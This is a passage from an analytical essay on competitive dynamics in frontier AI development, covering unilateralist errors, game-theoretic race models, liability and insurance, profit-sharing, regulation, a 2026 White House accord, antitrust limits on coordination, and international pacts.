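Leaders might also know the risk, have no rivals and still go ahead. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who sees a 75% chance of enormous benefits may think a 25% chance of disaster is worth taking. People can also come to regard a risk as normal even when they have measured it accurately. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that anaesthetists studied their patients' death rate closely for more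 than two decades without reducing it much, then cut it about a hundredfold with simple monitoring standards. Similarly, people in the race experiment took as much risk when the stated maximum was 90% as when it was 60%.

### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

Even if developers judge the danger correctly on average, one of them may underestimate it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members care only about the common good, and any member can take an action that affects everybody. They show that if each member acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because it only takes one member who overestimates its value.

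Suppose that hurrying carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that developers hurry if they estimate the risk at less than 25%. Their estimates are normally distributed around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each developer then has a 31% chance of hurrying by mistake. If *n* developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one hurries is 1 − 0.69ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
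|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 84% |

Those who go ahead would put the risk at about 19% on average. A survey of people building the technology would therefore understate the risk, even though nobody in the example is biased.

If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted together, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall from 84% to 13%. This works only because their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed research, they would make the same mistake, and averaging would not help.

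A developer can also allow for its own fallibility. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse is not inherent to all agents. If each of the five developers went ahead only when it estimated the risk at below about 15%, the chance that at least one would go ahead would fall back to 31%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent, and the same arithmetic gives this some support. If the true risk were 15%, so that going ahead was the right decision, a single developer would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but five would almost never all do so. Wrongly holding back is less serious than wrongly going ahead, though, because a developer that waits too long can still go ahead later.

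The curse can occur without rivalry, but rivalry makes it worse. A company in a race has reasons to keep its evidence secret and to see other people's hesitation as an opportunity, while a company that cares only about the common good can share its estimate and treat that hesitation as a warning. Rivalry also gives a company's staff a motive to believe that their own project is the safe one, because otherwise they would have to think they are doing harm or give up the race.

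One developer's error can also change what is best for another. With an enmity of 0.5 and a 30% risk, the two-developer game is a stag hunt. If one developer underestimates the risk and hurries, the other does better by hurrying too, even if it has judged the risk correctly. Its hurrying raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 51%.

We can combine this with the errors in the last example. Suppose each of two developers hurries if it estimates the risk at below 25%, or below 33% if it sees the other hurrying. Both hurry 29% of the time. In two-thirds of those cases, one of them would have been careful if the other had been. The overall chance of catastrophe is 22%, but it would be zero if both knew the true risk and trusted each other.

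By the two tests of causation, the first developer to hurry does so because of both its error and its rival. If it had estimated the risk correctly, it would have been careful as long as the other developer was, and in this game a developer without a rival is always careful. The second developer hurries only because of rivalry.

Optimism also makes an agreement look less valuable. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if racing carries a 75% risk, but by only 21 if it carries a 25% risk. A developer that believes the risk is 25% will give up less for such a rule, even if it would never break one.

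### Mistakes about rivals

A developer can judge the technology correctly and still be wrong about its competitors. In the RAND stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than two-thirds. Suppose the rival intends to hold back, but the first country puts the chance at 50% and accelerates. The rival accelerates in response, and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of the 6 it would have got if both had held back. Anyone who looked only at the result would think the first country's suspicion was justified.

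Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help start one. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says such talk is common in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins. Yet the paper says China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It also predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of it. A government that misjudged both its rival and the technology would race against an opponent that was not racing, towards a system more dangerous than it realised. However, the judgment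 about China is hard to verify, and China could start aiming for superintelligence later.

The original Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the mistake that started it has been discovered. Physicists who had fled Europe urged the United States to act because they feared a German atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found strong evidence of this. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project because its original purpose was gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The project continued because by then it had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

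Developers can also be wrong about what they are racing for. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares AI development to a "Trojan horse race", in which groups hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. AI Impacts wants to separate what people are doing from what is in their interest. Companies can behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma even when the real payoffs favour restraint.

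### Telling the explanations apart

Since an accurate developer and a mistaken one can both race, the best evidence comes from situations in which the two would act differently.

| Situation | If the developer mainly misjudges the danger | If it mainly fears its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| alarming evidence appears, and rivals carry on | it slows down | it slows down little, if at all |
| a rival credibly stops, and there is no new evidence | it carries on | it may slow down |
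| a precaution is cheap and causes no delay | it may not bother | it takes the precaution |
| somebody proposes an enforceable rule for all | it sees little need for one | it supports the rule |

OpenAI's pauses fit the first row, which suggests that at least some of its earlier risk-taking came from misjudgment. But the pauses were too limited to show how much speed OpenAI would give up over a longer period. They also do not test the second row, because no rival could conclude from them that OpenAI had left the race.

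The evidence on the last row has changed since Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They argued that someone who dreaded both superintelligence and a Chinese victory would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei did so in September 2026. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), and Altman said that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). People who thought the danger was negligible would have little reason to say this, unless they hoped to gain commercially from any resulting rules.

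Lobbying is a harder test for the competition explanation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Even a company that wanted rules for everyone might object to a badly drafted bill, or to a state law that did not bind foreign competitors, so the details of OpenAI's objections matter.

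The most useful evidence would be what companies write down before deciding whether to launch: how much they think a three-month delay would reduce the danger, what they expect rivals to do in that time, and whether they would wait if their rivals did. This would reveal more than an estimate of the total chance of catastrophe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could ask for these estimates and compare them with their own. If a company wrote that waiting would achieve almost nothing, but the evaluators thought it would reduce the risk by five percentage points, that would point to misjudgment. The evidence would point to rivalry if both agreed on five points and the company launched anyway because a competitor was about to.

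## What would make caution pay while rivals remain?

If a company launches early because a competitor is about to, its payoffs have to change, since correcting its estimate of the danger won't stop it. In the two-developer game, a developer gains by rushing against a careful rival when the added risk *r* is below *e*/2, where *e* is the developer's enmity. A remedy can lower the payoff from rushing, raise the payoff from finishing second, or take the choice away from every developer at once. It can also let rivals see each other's caution, so that they can believe promises to match it.

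### Making developers pay for the harm

With a rival close behind, the developer in the earlier example skipped safety tests to save 8 units. This added a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100 units and everyone else would lose 5,000. Its own expected loss was only 5 units. If a court could make it pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose 255 and would run the tests.

But if those 100 units are everything the company owns, a court cannot collect any more, so the expected loss stays at 5 with or without liability. Liability deters a company only from accidents that would leave it with assets to pay damages.

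The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for the risk of accidents too large for them to pay for. A company would owe punitive damages when a smaller accident came close to becoming one of these. Suppose skipping the tests also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a smaller accident. A penalty of more than 15 units for that accident would add more than 3 units to the expected loss, and the company would run the tests. To make the company account for all the harm to others, the penalty would have to be 1,250 units, which it could not pay. The penalty also has to grow with the value of the time saved by skipping the tests. If that time were worth 30 units, even a penalty that took everything the company owned would be too small.

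Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by making the company pay before any harm occurs. An insurer that covered 1,000 units of harm would have to charge about 50 more if the company skipped the tests, far more than the time saved is worth. This works only if the insurer can find out whether the company ran the tests and can afford to cover the harm.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. American law requires reactor operators to buy insurance, and if the damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that cover, all of them must contribute to a shared fund. Each operator can therefore lose money when another is careless. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants. But the law also caps what the industry has to pay, so much of the loss from a very large accident would still fall on the public.

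### Making second place less costly

A developer with less to lose by coming second has less reason to hurry. If enmity is 0.5, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0.5. If each of two developers then buys a quarter of the other, the winner gets three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 0.5, or 0.875, and the loser gets 0.625.

Under a Windfall Clause, the money goes to the public instead. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any profits that are enormous even compared with the world economy. The last row below assumes that the winner gives away a quarter of its prize.

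| Arrangement | Safe win | Safe loss | Haste pays against a careful rival up to | Haste pays against a fast rival up to | Each developer's payoff at a 22% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 0.46 (both fast) |
| Each owns a quarter of the other | 0.875 | 0.625 | 14% | 17% | 0.75 (both careful) |
| Winner donates a quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 | 17% | 20% | 0.63 (both careful) |

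At a risk of 22%, the developers start in a prisoner's dilemma, and either arrangement makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. Even donating leaves them better off, because it prevents a race. At a risk of 5%, they would race with or without a clause, so the donation would only cost them money. This fits what Bova, Müller and Harack found in 2021 when they added a Windfall Clause to a model of AI competition. In a wide range of cases, firms gained by joining the clause, and they joined more often when the competition was more dangerous.

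A promise to share profits has to hold until somebody wins, when breaking it would be most profitable. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Profit sharing also does little about the rewards of winning other than profit. For example, a share of a rival's revenue would not reassure a government that fears the rival's military power.

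If all the developers merged into one, there would be no rival left to race. In Gan's model, racing developers stop slowing down at a threshold of *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the discount rate. With only one developer, the threshold is *r*, the same as under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 6%. Merging three companies into two would help much less, and in Polborn's 2025 model it would slightly increase the danger.

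A single developer would still ignore harm to the public, and its customers would have no other supplier. If the technology is as powerful as it is in the race models, the developer's managers would also hold power that no competitor could check.

In theory, developers could remove the advantage of being early and stay separate if they published every advance in capability immediately. Each developer would then bear all the extra danger from its own research, because that research would move everyone forward together. Gan finds that three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule under these conditions. But this result requires complete and immediate publication. By Gan's numbers, a developer that withheld its findings for six months could raise its chance of beating two equal rivals from 33% to 44%. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out,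 and people who wanted to misuse them.

### Rules that bind every developer

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, the common rule cuts the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. If only one of three developers makes that cut, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals may respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

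A voluntary pledge by all three developers would not last. At the common rule's pace, another month's delay would reduce the danger by only 0.25%, but a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least 8.3%.

Rules can also slow a race when moving fast would be better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless developers move *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. In the model, developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

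Suppose the final prize is close and dwarfs any income along the way. Two careful developers share each prize, and we can call what each earns in a given time 1. Two careless developers finish *s* races in that time and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*). Both do better by being careful if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But carelessness can spread even when it makes everyone poorer. A careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize and earns 2*s*(1 − *p*), while the careful one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, being careful earns ½ on average and being careless earns 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2. Caution therefore spreads only if

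*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads without regulation | Effect of enforcing caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | carelessness | carelessness | delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | caution | carelessness | makes developers better off |
| above 78% | caution | caution | none |

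When the prize is many steps away, income along the way matters more, and caution often spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues find that policy may even need to encourage risk-taking in some of these cases.

The case against regulating low risks depends on who suffers the setbacks. At a 20% risk, careless developers earn 1.2 each instead of 1, but each also has an average of 0.3 setbacks over the same period. If each setback causes outsiders a loss of more than about 0.67, outsiders lose more than the developers gain. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when setbacks also hit the other racers, but that finding doesn't cover harm to the public.

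A penalty must also be large compared with the prize. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator has a 50% chance at each step of catching a careless developer, which then loses its income from that step. Carelessness still spreads, because the prize is worth 100 per step of the race and the income only about 4.

Licensing can make careless developers risk losing the prize itself. Suppose a regulator has probability *q* of blocking a careless developer from releasing its finished system. The developer then collects its winnings with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) instead of 1 − *p*. With a 50% chance of a setback and the same speeds as before, caution spreads if the regulator catches more than 56% of careless developers. It has to catch them before release, so it needs tests that can reveal what a developer has skipped.

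### What the White House Accord leaves unchanged

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

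The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets no penalties. The vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

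Nothing in the accord limits how fast a company develops its models. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits might still push companies to do more safety research, so Gan calculates what would happen if every developer had to devote more of its computing power to that research.

| Computing power for safety research | Computing power racing developers use for capability research | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
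|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4.1% |

In the last row, developers put everything that remains into capability research and leave nothing for their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls by 21 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but a limit on speed would reduce the chance far more without any extra safety research.

Developers in Gan's model already know the risk, and each sets a single pace for the whole race, so the model leaves out two other ways audits could help. An auditor could tell a company that it has underestimated the danger, and if that mistake was why the company hurried, it might then slow down. Audits could also show rivals that a company is keeping its word, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results, so rivals may learn little from them.

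### Why cheaper safety can lead to more speed

Better safety research may not reduce risk while the payoffs still reward risk-taking, because a developer can use it to build a more capable system at the same risk. Suppose competition makes a developer willing to run a 10% risk, and each level of capability adds 2 percentage points, so it builds a system at level 5. A new safety technique then halves the risk per level. If the developer stays at level 5, the risk falls to 5%, but if it goes on to level 10, the risk is 10% again. If its rivals do the same, no developer gains an advantage over the others.

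In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, less burdensome precautions made the race safer, but teams could not choose how capable to be. Trager and colleagues modelled the trade-off between safety and performance and let developers choose both. They showed that developers may give up part of a safety improvement for more performance, and that total risk can rise in some cases.

Gan finds that racing cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because racing developers speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research is still worth doing in this model, but a rule that applied to all developers would preserve more of its benefit.

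Subsidies and taxes can have similar side effects. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. When developers are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as desired. But a government that subsidises a developer only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes matters worse.

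### Making promises checkable

Rivals have little reason to trust an agreement that each could break in secret. In the repeated version of the RAND prisoner's dilemma, restraint lasts if there is less than a 50% chance that AGI arrives before a rival notices cheating and reacts. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner when AI advances faster. If a country that cheats has a 5% chance of reaching AGI each month, its rival has about 13 months to notice and react. If the chance is 20% a month, the rival has only three months.

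Outside evaluators working inside a company, like those Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in, could notice a secret training run soon after it began. But they need permission to tell rivals or a regulator, and a government is unlikely to give foreign evaluators the same access to a military project.

Monitoring computing power requires less access. Advanced chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, only a few companies can make them, and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips used for large training runs occasionally save a copy of the model being trained. Inspectors could then check whether the copies matched the training the developer had declared.

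Counting chips is not enough to enforce a limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model, a developer that races and one that obeys the common rule have the same chips and differ only in how many they use for capability research. An inspector would have to distinguish this research from serving customers, which is difficult because much of the time in reinforcement learning is also spent generating answers. Better algorithms can also speed up progress without any change in computing power.

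### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which allows a company to show that an agreement helps competition more than it harms it. Safety is an awkward defence because it is not a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures.

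On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer his rivals accepted in public. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

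The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Each company can also slow down on its own. Joint work on safety research and technical standards is probably legal if it is narrow enough. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. A private agreement on how quickly to improve competing models is much riskier legally.

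The legal risk of agreeing to hold back can encourage racing. In the RAND stag hunt, each side gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if it alone accelerates. If companies had these payoffs and an agreement exposed each of them to expected legal costs of 1.5, mutual restraint would be worth only 4.5. Accelerating would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

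An exemption would remove that burden, but it could also protect agreements that harm the public. European antitrust authorities punished German carmakers for agreeing to limit the size of their exhaust-cleaning tanks, which was also cooperation on a technical matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance from the agencies instead, such as letters telling companies in advance whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan. One expert thought the 1978 ruling might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

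The companies have found little support in the administration for an antitrust exemption. Senators sought to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in an opinion article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

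Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself. Companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with their competitors.

### Rivals beyond the reach of national law

A national law binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. The formula in Gan's model gives a 6% chance of catastrophe if all three developers obey the common rule, but 39% if two obey and the third, in another country, keeps racing at full speed. The third might slow down once it was far ahead, but that possibility would do little to reassure a government that feared losing the race.

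A country whose developers are ahead can accept some delay. If they lead by six months, a rule that delays them by three months leaves them in front. But using up the lead is also dangerous, because the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that developers may cut more precautions when they know they are nearly level.

The leader could instead give its rival a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. Their research also produces useful advances along the way and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact it describes, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same, but it keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the pact, the race resumes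 permanently.

The leader can be certain it will finish first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader experiments, and the follower receives only what the leader has already tried.

A leader can persuade its rival to stop racing more reliably by sharing knowledge than by paying cash. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and the rival, expecting this, would refuse the deal. If it paid all the money at once, the rival could take it and carry on racing. Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing deal can survive even when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

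Whether the pact works can depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the paper's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather race than share. When ordinary advances are very profitable, the pact fails whatever the size of the lead. AI systems already earn billions of dollars a year, which makes it harder to persuade a follower to stop its own research.

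The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to join. They acknowledge that alliances also mattered and that critics believe the aid spread weapons technology. That objection is more serious for AI because, while inspectors can tell fuel for a power station from material for a bomb, the knowledge behind a useful AI system may be most of what a state needs to build a dangerous one.

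States can also penalize countries that stay out of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in them between members and non-members. A country that refused to join therefore lost customers and suppliers. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could likewise sell them only to states that accept limits and inspections. This would put pressure on a state that depends on imported chips, but much less on one that can make its own.
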